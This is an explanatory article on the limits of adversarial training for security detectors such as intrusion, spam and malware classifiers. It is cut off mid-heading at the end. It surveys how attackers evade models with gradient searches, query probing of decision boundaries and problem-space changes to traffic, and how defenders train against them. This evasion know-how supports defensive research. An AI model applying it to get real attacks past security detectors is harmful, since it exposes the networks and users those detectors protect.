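# Limits of adversarial training against continually evolving adversarial samples

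## What is being defended, and what does it mean for an attacker to adapt?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer trains the model on adversarial samples (called "adversarial examples" in much of the literature), which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that the model misjudges them, paired with the correct labels. The method is useful in security, where much of the software now consists of detectors, models that score each file, message or network connection and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Attackers can change what they send to avoid the alert. How much adversarial training helps depends largely on how different their new samples can be from the ones the developer trained on.

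### From packets to an alert

An attacker might run a program that guesses passwords against a server that accepts remote logins. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual deployment, in which the router at the edge of the network forwards all incoming traffic to an intrusion detection system. Early systems searched the contents of each packet. Because of encryption and the volume of traffic, many newer ones use flow records, which summarise a whole exchange between two machines with details such as how long it lasted and how many bytes went each way.

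In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) builds a detector that turns each flow into 82 numbers, most of which describe the count, size and timing of packets in each direction. Zaro dropped addresses, ports and timestamps because, in a benchmark, they can reveal which flows are attacks without describing the attack itself. The model reduces the 82 numbers to a single score. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for 20,000 harmless flows that the model had not trained on, so about 200 of them scored above it. If the password-guessing flow also scores above the threshold, an alert appears on a console and a human analyst decides what to do.

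That 1% is the maximum false alarm rate. Even at that rate, a network that carries a million harmless flows a day would produce about 10,000 false alerts daily, so the operator cannot simply lower the threshold until every attack crosses it.

Developers train models for this job in two ways. Zaro's main detectors learned from labelled flows, some harmless and some from six attack families (groups of attacks with a common purpose and method, such as port scans or password guessing). For comparison, Zaro also trained two normal-only detectors, which learn from harmless traffic alone and flag whatever departs from it. In practice, people call both sorts anomaly detectors. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) applies the term to models trained on unlabelled data, to models trained on data presumed entirely normal, and to models that also get a few labelled anomalies. The distinction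 matters here because adversarial training needs attacks to alter and label, and a normal-only detector has none in its training data.

The older alternative is signature-based detection, which looks for traces of past attacks. It raises few false alarms, but Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that signatures quickly become outdated as attackers change their methods. Anomaly-based detection can flag an unfamiliar attack if it changes behaviour enough to notice.

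### Counting successes and failures

Accuracy, the share of all inputs judged correctly, is a poor measure for any of these systems because attacks are rare. If one flow in a thousand is malicious, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.9% accurate. The table gives three rates that are more useful than accuracy for one of Zaro's detectors, a small convolutional neural network. The counts were calculated from Zaro's averages over five runs and rounded.

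| Input | Flows | Alert | No alert | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless flows | 40,000 | 416 | 39,584 | False-positive rate: 416 / 40,000 = 1.0% |
| Attack flows, unaltered | 14,642 | 14,635 | 7 | Detection rate: 14,635 / 14,642 = 99.95% |
| The same attack flows, altered to evade | 14,642 | 3,221 | 11,421 | Attack success rate: 11,421 / 14,642 = 78% |

Zaro states that the 99.95% is an upper bound, because flows from the same attack session appeared in both the training and the test data. The 78% comes from a stress test that let a typical feature grow or shrink by a factor of about five. When the limit was closer to a factor of two, 97% of the flows were still flagged under the same attack method.

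Attack success rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 attacks before they are altered and 30 afterwards, and still misses the 40 it missed at first. The success rate is 70% over all 100 attacks, but 50% over the 60 that the detector originally flagged. Published studies use both conventions.

### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker can see

The bottom row of the table is an example of evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion from poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with training, for instance by planting misleading data where someone will later train a model on it. Poisoning requires access to the training set, and Apruzzese and colleagues think reliable access is unrealistic in most organisations. They do describe an indirect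 route where the defender retrains periodically. An attacker already inside the network can generate traffic that may end up in the next training set, but has no way of checking whether it did.

How an attacker can evade a model depends heavily on what they can find out about it. With full access to the model (the white-box case), they can calculate which change to the input lowers the score fastest. If they see only scores, they can try changes one at a time and keep those that help. If they see only alerts, they can search for the point at which the decision flips, and according to NIST, recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. An attacker who cannot query the target may train a substitute model on similar data, prepare adversarial samples against it, and hope they also fool the target.

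Testing a model against one attack with full access (a white-box attack) does not show that it will resist attackers with less access. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) holds that a model which withstands white-box attacks must resist weaker black-box ones, but this is true only if the white-box attack is the best possible one. In Zaro's stress test, a search that used only scores cut the convolutional network's detection to 18.7%, while an attack with full access cut it to 22.0%. For a second neural model, the figures were 66.7% and 82.4%. The two attacks ran on samples with different mixes of attack families, so the margins are rough.

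Network attackers seldom see even the detector's alerts. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, alerts go to the defender's console, and each probe the attacker sends is suspicious traffic that other defences may detect. They describe three exceptions. The detector may block traffic automatically, so the attacker can see which connections get through. The attacker may have broken into the logs or the console. Or the organisation may use a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test privately. Outside those cases, the attacker they consider most realistic has guessed some of the features the detector uses, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

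Recent papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *PLAA* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the features nor the model. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows both the features and the type of model, and who has enough harmless traffic to train a substitute. An operator can learn little about one setting from a success rate measured in the other.

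Even the least informed attacker must know which kinds of change could affect the system's decision, as Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*. For example, adding code that never runs does nothing against a malware detector that monitors a program's behavior as it runs.

Evasion does not always require calculation, either. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among them, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Because the study covered only cases the detector was unsure about, it excluded any attack that had fully fooled the detector, so it provides little evidence of how common more elaborate methods are.

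### Changing the numbers and changing the attack

In the experiment behind the table, Zaro altered the 82 numbers directly. A real attacker cannot do that, because the defender's software computes the numbers from the traffic. The attacker has to change them by altering the traffic.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define the difference precisely. Let z be the real object, such as a program or a sequence of packets, and φ(z) its feature vector. The detector raises an alert when the model's score, s(φ(z)), exceeds a threshold τ. An attack in feature space requires a change δ to the vector such that s(φ(z) + δ) ≤ τ. An attack in what they call the problem space requires a transformation T of the object itself, such that s(φ(T(z))) ≤ τ and T(z) still does what the attacker wants. For software, there is generally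 no way to run φ backwards from a desired vector to a working object. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

The password guesser shows how it bites. Suppose longer flows get lower scores. The attacker can lengthen a flow by pausing between guesses, but the pauses also change the gaps between packets and the number of bytes per second, and one of those changes may push the score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. They also list four constraints that any real attack has to meet:

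- The attacker must have the means to make the change. Pausing is easy, while dictating the server's replies is not.
- The altered object must keep its function, which here means that the server still receives valid login attempts.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive any processing that happens before the model sees it, such as a filter that strips out padding.

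Researchers disagree about how much protection these constraints give. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats the mapping problem as a serious barrier, and argues that even studies that alter packets fail to check whether the attack still works. But Pierazzi and colleagues built working Android malware that evaded both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, typically within minutes per app. Programs may be easier to pad than network sessions, where a second machine has to respond.

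Zaro's results fall somewhere between. The attacks altered only the 42 features that a sender can influence, yet between 74% and 93% of the altered flows had inconsistent values, such as a byte rate that did not equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro corrected these values after every step, the attack worked about as well as before. The convolutional network flagged 20.7% of the altered flows, compared with 18.7% without the correction. Even when the values are consistent, there may be no packet sequence that would produce them.

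Designing a defence requires assuming some limit on what attackers can do. The altered versions of an input that are assumed possible are called the perturbation set. In feature space, this set is often a small box around the original vector. The box is mathematically convenient but matches real attacks only loosely, because it contains vectors that no traffic could produce and excludes large changes that an attacker could make with little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues found that limiting the size of the feature change matters less when the attacker modifies real objects.

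### Three ways for the data to change

A detector can also get worse without anyone trying to evade it. Concept drift means any change over time in the data a deployed model receives, so the term covers changes with very different causes.

Ordinary data changes over time. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier harmless traffic and tested on later traffic from the same recordings, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to 1.4–1.6%.

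The mix of attacks changes too. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites one user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". It soon subsided, and the words peculiar to it became little use for predicting spam. A filter trained the month before would have been unprepared for the cards, although the sellers had not designed them to beat a filter.

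Spammers started writing "v.ia.g.ra" because filters had begun to scan message bodies for the ordinary spelling. Some filters responded by stripping out stray punctuation and treating it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to get past filters that weighed words statistically.

Only the spammer's respelling is adaptation in the strict sense. If the filters had worked differently, that change would have taken another form or not happened, but the playing cards would have arrived anyway. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three marks of what it calls adversarial drift: it affects only malicious inputs, it depends on the model in use, and it is intended to subvert that model. The first mark alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the playing cards also changed only the malicious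 inputs. They differ mainly in whether the change depended on the deployed model. An adaptive attacker is therefore one who changes method in response to the defence or its outputs.

The distinction is easy to miss in practice because a falling detection rate looks much the same whatever the cause. Researchers also use terms inconsistently. Zaro uses "zero-day" only for attack families absent from training, while others use it for altered versions of attacks already in the training data. The remedies also differ. Sethi and Kantardzic criticise standard methods of handling drift for assuming that the change is benign and that an update will fix it. An attacker can study the updated model and respond to it.

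### From spam filters to adversarial training

Research also began in earnest with spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data miner's actions don't affect the data. They argued that in spam filtering, fraud detection and intrusion detection, a classifier can deteriorate rapidly after deployment as the adversary learns to defeat it. They and others showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past the simple linear filters of the day while keeping it readable.

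Attackers and defenders adapted just as quickly outside the laboratory. According to Biggio and Roli, in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to defeat the extraction, and defenders turned to models trained on low-level visual features.

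In 2013 two groups, one led by Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently found a general method for working out the alteration from the model's own gradients, which show how the score responds to each part of the input. The method worked on image-classifying neural networks, often with changes too small for a person to notice, and research on the subject grew enormously. Biggio and Roli are a little impatient with newcomers who date the whole field from that discovery.

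Adversarial training grew out of the same work. Once developers could generate adversarial samples easily, they could add them to the training data with the right labels. NIST still lists the method among the most promising defences against evasion, but notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat and that stronger attacks have broken many published defences. Biggio and Roli would class it as proactive, because the designer simulates attacks before deployment. However, the designer chooses which attacks to simulate, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

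## What does adversarial training cover, and what does it leave out?

In adversarial training, the developer picks a perturbation set, looks in it for the altered version of each input that the model handles worst, and trains the model on that version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective that much later work has adopted:

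min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ are the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, S is the perturbation set, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ in S that produces the highest loss, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing θ to keep that loss small on average.

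If the worst loss for an input is small enough, no change in S can fool the model on that input. But this guarantee holds only if the search found the worst change in S, and it doesn't cover attackers who use changes outside S.

### One training step

Suppose a detector scores each input by adding two features, x1 + x2, and raises an alert when the score is above 2. An attack at (3, 3) scores 6. The developer assumes an attacker can move each feature by at most 1, so S is the square around the attack from (2, 2) to (4, 4).

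The usual way to search the square is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small move many times:

1. Start at a random point in the square, say (3.2, 2.7).
2. Calculate how the loss responds to each feature. The correct label is "attack", so the loss rises as the score falls, and both features should go down. Move each by a fixed amount, say 0.5, to reach (2.7, 2.2).
3. Repeat. The next move leads to (2.2, 1.7), which is outside the square, so go back to the nearest point inside it, (2.2, 2). This is the projection.
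4. One more move and projection lead to (2, 2). Its score is 4, the lowest in the square.

The developer then updates the parameters as if (2, 2) were an ordinary training input labelled "attack". The next step repeats the search against the updated model.

Each move replaces x with Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the set. Mądry and colleagues made seven moves per update when they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each move changed a pixel value by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the total change to each value could not exceed 8.

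Training on the worst point might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst point shifts when the parameters change. Mądry and colleagues justify the method with Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions, a small step against the gradient at the worst point reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to their networks, which are not perfectly smooth, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Still, the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments.

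Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced a search that needs less computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM makes one move of the full permitted size. For the two-feature detector, it goes straight from (3, 3) to (2, 2). This method finds the worst permitted point for any linear score, but in a neural network the gradient can change along the way, so a single large move may miss that point.

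### How large a change the training covers

The same detector can fail as soon as the attacker can do more than the developer assumed.

| What the attacker can change | Lowest-scoring point | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 3) | 6 | Yes |
| Each feature by 1 | (2, 2) | 4 | Yes |
| Each feature by 2.1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | No |
| One feature by 5, the other not at all | (−2, 3) | 1 | No |

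Training on the original square doesn't train the detector to catch the last two. A developer who considered only small changes to every part of the input would also overlook an attacker who makes one big change.

For a linear detector with any number of features, the worst case has a simple formula. Write the score as w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A change δ alters the score by w · δ, which is the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. If each feature can move by up to ε, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every feature the full distance against the sign of its weight. Feature i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so the worst-case score is

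w · x + b − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example this is 6 − 2ε, so the detector catches the attack for any ε below 2. For an attacker who can move only one feature, by up to c, the amount to subtract is c times the largest absolute weight.

Under this formula, small changes can be very damaging because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the drop in score grows with the number of features even when ε stays the same. If a detector gave a weight of 1 to each of the 42 features that Zaro considers within a sender's influence, moving each by 0.1 would lower the score by 4.2.

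A finite number of training samples can sometimes cover an infinite set. The square around (3, 3) contains infinitely many points, but a linear detector that catches the lowest-scoring corner catches all of them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, are therefore too sweeping when they argue that adversarial training must fail because it adds a finite number of samples and "cannot possibly hope to cover an infinite space". Their objection is stronger for neural networks, where the worst point can be anywhere in the set and no formula gives its location.

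Training on many random samples is a poor substitute for searching for the worst one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM samples. Training with random changes of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on FGSM samples reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes push the score up about as often as down, so they largely cancel out.

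### Stored samples and fresh samples

"Adversarial training" refers to two different practices. Some developers generate a set of attacks once, add it to the training data and train as usual. Others search for new adversarial samples against the current model at every step, as in the PGD procedure above. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014, and wrote that they "continually update" their supply of adversarial examples.

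A fixed attack set can fail even against changes the developer planned for. Suppose the attacker can move each feature of the two-feature detector by 2.1. The developer finds the worst point, (0.9, 0.9), stores it with the label "attack" and retrains. The new detector scores inputs as 4x1 − x2 and still raises an alert above 2. It catches both the original attack, which scores 9, and the stored sample, which scores 2.7. But the attacker can now lower the first feature and raise the second to reach (0.9, 5.1), which scores −1.5 and evades detection. That point was already in the perturbation set, but the old detector gave it a score of 6, so the developer didn't need to store it then. A search against the new detector would have found it at the next step.

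Stored samples help against an attacker who cannot examine the current model. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers partly on samples made against other, fixed models, then attacked the classifiers with samples made on held-out models. An undefended network, Inception v3, misclassified 51.2% of images under the worst of these transferred attacks. Ordinary adversarial training with a one-step search reduced that to 40.8%, and adding samples from the fixed models reduced it to about 34%. However, an attacker with full access to the network trained on these added samples did roughly as well as against the ordinary adversarially trained network, which misclassified 58% of images under a two-step attack.

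Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that a future attacker can cause. The bound assumes that the attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the fixed models used in training, but an adaptive attacker tries to violate that assumption.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a mixture of the two practices. The researchers trained a private version of Magika, a file-type classifier used in malware detection, on fresh samples generated at each step against the public version, which never changed. The private model resisted five-byte alterations better than before, but samples made on the public model still fooled it when the attacker could alter more bytes. An attacker could also apply the same training to a substitute model and use that model to prepare samples.

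### When the search is too weak

Training on fresh adversarial samples is not enough if the search that produces them is poor. Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on fresh one-step samples. Its error under that one-step attack was 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an undefended network. When they added a small random change to the input before calculating the gradient, keeping the same limit on the total change, its error rose to 64.8%.

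The training loss had fallen for another reason. Near each image, the network's loss had become so sharply curved that the gradient was a poor guide to the damaging changes. On an undefended network, the one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that a longer search could find, but on the trained network only 7%. So the training had mainly weakened the attack used to generate the samples, and many damaging inputs remained.

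A more extreme version is now called catastrophic overfitting, a term from *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020). Accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero, often within one pass through the training data. Meanwhile, accuracy against the one-step training attack rises and can exceed accuracy on unaltered images, so a developer who tested only with that attack would miss the failure.

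*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to training with changes of only one size. A network trained on one-step changes of 8/255 per pixel stayed accurate when tested with one-step changes of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. It had learned to resist changes close to the size it was trained on, so an attacker could succeed with smaller ones.

Their remedy varies the size of the move and adjusts its maximum according to how curved the loss is. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a network trained with their method classified 35.54% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, compared with 0.42% for a network trained with plain FGSM. Two earlier remedies that work on the usual benchmarks stayed below 2%. A developer who applies a fast training method from image research to network traffic should therefore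 test it with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

Variety seems to help with malware too. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two ways of collecting training samples for malware detectors. One optimises each altered program separately. The other trains an attack policy that tries many sequences of changes, and keeps the samples it produces along the way. The policy's samples covered more of the possible ways to evade detection, and the robustness they gave carried over more widely.

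### How much of its own set a trained model withstands

Even a careful search during training leaves the model vulnerable to many changes in the perturbation set. Researchers usually measure this vulnerability with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly whichever change in the set an attacker chooses. In practice, they estimate it with the best attacks they have, so a better attack can only lower the measured value.

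Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was close to the best attack an adversary could make with gradients. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tracks the strongest known attack on each model, lists the model from their paper at 44.04%. If the two models are comparable, years of better attacks have lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

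Defences have improved since. The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinarily trained network on the list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when attackers stay within the assumed limit. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

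Some scores have also dropped after further testing. One CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the current leader's score, but an attack adapted to the model's design reduced that to 73.10%.

The evidence for security detectors is thinner and harder to interpret. *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy, 2019) applied the min-max objective to network intrusion detection. The attacker had full access to the model and could alter the features of attack records directly. Three of the four attack methods evaded the undefended detector essentially every time, and the fourth succeeded on 64.4% of attack records. After adversarial training with any one of the methods, the four attacks evaded detection on 15.7% to 28.6% of records.

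That is a big improvement, and the remaining failures may be less serious than they look. The undefended detector missed 18.4% of attack records before anyone altered them, so some of the evasions probably needed no alteration. However, all four methods were gradient-based searches of the same kind of perturbation set, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who change the traffic in other ways.

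In a more recent and tougher test, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained a second model, a verifier, to reject inputs that an image classifier had probably misclassified. Each training step used PGD to search for images that fooled both the classifier and the current verifier. The verifier's threshold was set to reject about 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the adversarial samples that fooled the classifier still got past the verifier, even though the attack was of the same type and size as in training. Two other attacks with the same limit did about equally well, which suggests that the verifier had not simply overfitted to PGD. An attack that limited the combined change to all pixels, instead of the change to each one, got past the verifier 96% of the time.

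### What it costs

A larger perturbation set S protects against more attacks but usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the two-feature example, the developer could lower the detector's threshold from 2 to 1.7 to catch the attack when each feature can move by 2.1. The detector would then also flag every harmless input that scores between 1.7 and 2. Changing the weights may work better, but if S grows until it contains attacks that are indistinguishable from harmless inputs, no detector can classify both correctly.

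Neural networks can learn more complicated decision boundaries, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need them. When trained against PGD, their small networks predicted the same class for every input, although they could learn the task well from unaltered data. Even their wide CIFAR-10 network, which reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, was about eight points less accurate with PGD training.

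*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss across 186 adversarially trained image classifiers by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure fell to 14.0 when Bunzel compared only models with exactly matching designs. The comparisons rely on published accuracies, so differences in training data and technique account for some of the gap. Two of the adversarially trained models slightly outperformed their ordinary counterparts.

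Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered their error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The adversarially trained Inception v3 network had the same error on unaltered images as the undefended version, 22.0%, though it still failed against the randomised attack.

Developers of malware detectors face a similar trade-off. In the Magika experiment, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed ten altered bytes per sample, and to below 90% with fifteen. The researchers did not pursue the defence further because even a small loss would affect millions of users. In *REPLICANT*, adversarial training lowered the average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, by 3.1 or 5.6 points in the first month of testing, depending on how the samples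 were collected. Neither accuracy nor F1 shows how many of the extra errors are false alarms and how many are missed attacks, which have very different consequences for an operator.

Adversarial training also takes longer because, with seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one. Wong and Rice showed that one-step training with a random start could reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, compared with ten hours for an earlier fast method. The shorter training time makes one-step training attractive despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting. By contrast, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard used 300 million additional synthetic images.

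Longer adversarial training can also make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. In its experiments, the peak came just after the first reduction in the learning rate, at the hundredth pass through the data. A different formulation of the training objective removed the effect, but with the standard one, developers need to test against attacks throughout training and save the model from near the peak.

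The search can be much slower when the developer uses a dedicated malware attack instead of PGD. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests detectors that developers update periodically as malware changes. The researchers ran PGD inside each training step, but they had to generate samples with a malware attack called MalGuise before training began. When they used MalGuise to alter only the newer data, each update took 0.76 hours. Altering the older data as well raised that to 18.4 hours, including 17.66 hours spent generating samples from the older data.

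## How do attackers adapt to a detector that stays the same?

A deployed detector usually keeps the same parameters until its next update, so what an attacker learns about it stays true until then. The attacker can learn from the detector's outputs, prepare samples on a substitute model, change something the defence assumed was fixed, or switch to a different attack instead of disguising the current one.

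### Learning from the detector's answers

For example, an attacker might see only whether the two-feature detector raises an alert, which it does when x1 + x2 is above 2. The attacker has an attack at (3, 3), which the detector flags, and a harmless input at (0, 0), which it accepts. The detector's output must change somewhere on the line between them.

The attacker tries the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5). It raises an alert, so the boundary lies between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The next midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), raises no alert, so the boundary lies between (0.75, 0.75) and (1.5, 1.5). Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original length and locate the boundary to within about 0.003 on each feature. In general, narrowing an interval of length G to length η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up.

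Halving also works on the curved boundary of a neural network, because the detector always gives different answers at the two ends of the interval. However, it finds only one crossing point, and the sample there may no longer work as an attack, for example after being altered from (3, 3) to (1, 1).

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore gave each alteration a cost, and asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap one that the detector accepts. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their cost function is

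a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the attack that the attacker would most like to send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit.

For linear detectors with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible cost. The number of queries grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The attacker uses searches like the one above to learn how much weight the detector gives each feature relative to the others, and then has to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

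For example, the retrained detector that scores inputs as 4x1 − x2 gives the attack at (3, 3) a score of 9, which has to fall by 7. The attacker can either lower x1 by 1.75 or raise x2 by 7. If both features take the same effort per unit to change, the attacker should change x1. If x1 takes five times as much effort per unit, lowering it takes 8.75 units of effort and raising x2 takes 7, so the attacker should change x2.

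Words in an email are harder to handle because each is either present or absent, with no midpoint to try. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know this about every feature. If the attacker considers all changes equally bad, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

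In one experiment, a simulated spammer probed two kinds of spam filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The spammer sent test messages to an account behind the filter and varied their words, in 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the spammer could vary | Median words changed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
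| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

With the shorter list, the spammer needed about a tenth as many test messages and had to change only a few more words. The medians exclude trials in which changing words in the message body never affected the filter's output (16.3% of trials against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). In the remaining trials, the spammer never had to change more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words.

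### How many answers the attacker needs

Most detectors are not linear. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors whose flagged or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These detectors include linear ones and some normal-only ones, such as a detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of typical traffic.

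They also showed that the attacker can evade the detector without mapping its boundary. The number of queries needed to map a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, while finding one low-effort way around it can be much easier.

The easier case is a convex flagged region with the cost function above. The attacker picks a cost C and tests every sample that reaches C by changing a single feature, up or down. With D features, that is at most 2D samples. If the detector flags them all, it must also flag everything between them, so no evasion costs less than C. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. Either way, the attacker can narrow the range that contains the lowest evasion cost and repeat with a new C.

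Suppose there are 42 features, the number Zaro considers within a sender's influence, and the attacker knows that the smallest change that evades the detector measures between 1 and 16 units. The attacker can find an evasive change at most 10% larger than the smallest in five rounds of at most 84 queries, or 420 in all. Nelson and colleagues give a refined method that needs fewer queries. They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, here 42.

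If the region the detector accepts is convex, the smallest change that evades detection may involve many features at once, and testing features one at a time can miss it. A randomised method can handle this case with a number of queries that grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. For 42 features, D⁵ is about 131 million, so even a polynomial number of queries can be impractical. If the flagged region is convex instead, and changes are measured by straight-line distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially. These bounds apply to attackers who want to evade detection with close to the smallest possible change. An attacker who will accept any sample that evades detection may need far fewer queries.

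Adversarial training does little to lengthen the attacker's search for a version of the attack that the detector accepts. The number of queries depends mainly on the number of features and the precision the attacker wants, and neither changes when training moves the decision boundary. But training can make the result less useful. If the boundary moves further from the original attack, the closest accepted version differs more from the original and may no longer serve the attacker's purpose.

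Both papers make generous assumptions about the attacker. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and always gets a consistent answer from a detector that does not change. They also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of values, but on a real network there may be no packets that produce the midpoint between an attack and a harmless flow. Nelson and colleagues ignore stealth too, though they note that starting every query from the intended attack makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. A separate body of theory covers detectors that keep learning while an attacker chooses their inputs.

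The few available results from real services suggest that query attacks are harder there. Recent studies have reported success rates above 95% for these attacks on image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds them less effective on commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses Facebook's spam detection as a case study. The system has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The final decision combines several layers and comes after a delay. Limiting feedback in this way is itself a defence, because a spammer may not be able to tell which message caused the decision.

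Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, rate query-based attacks on network intrusion detection as low in real-world feasibility, because such attacks need many queries and are easy for defenders to spot. Their own method needs little interaction with the target, which gives them some incentive to rate the alternatives low, but their reasoning agrees with what Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues concluded in 2021 about who sees the alerts.

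Skilled attackers can evade a detector with far fewer queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have needed fewer queries simply because they spent more time thinking.

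### Preparing attacks on a substitute

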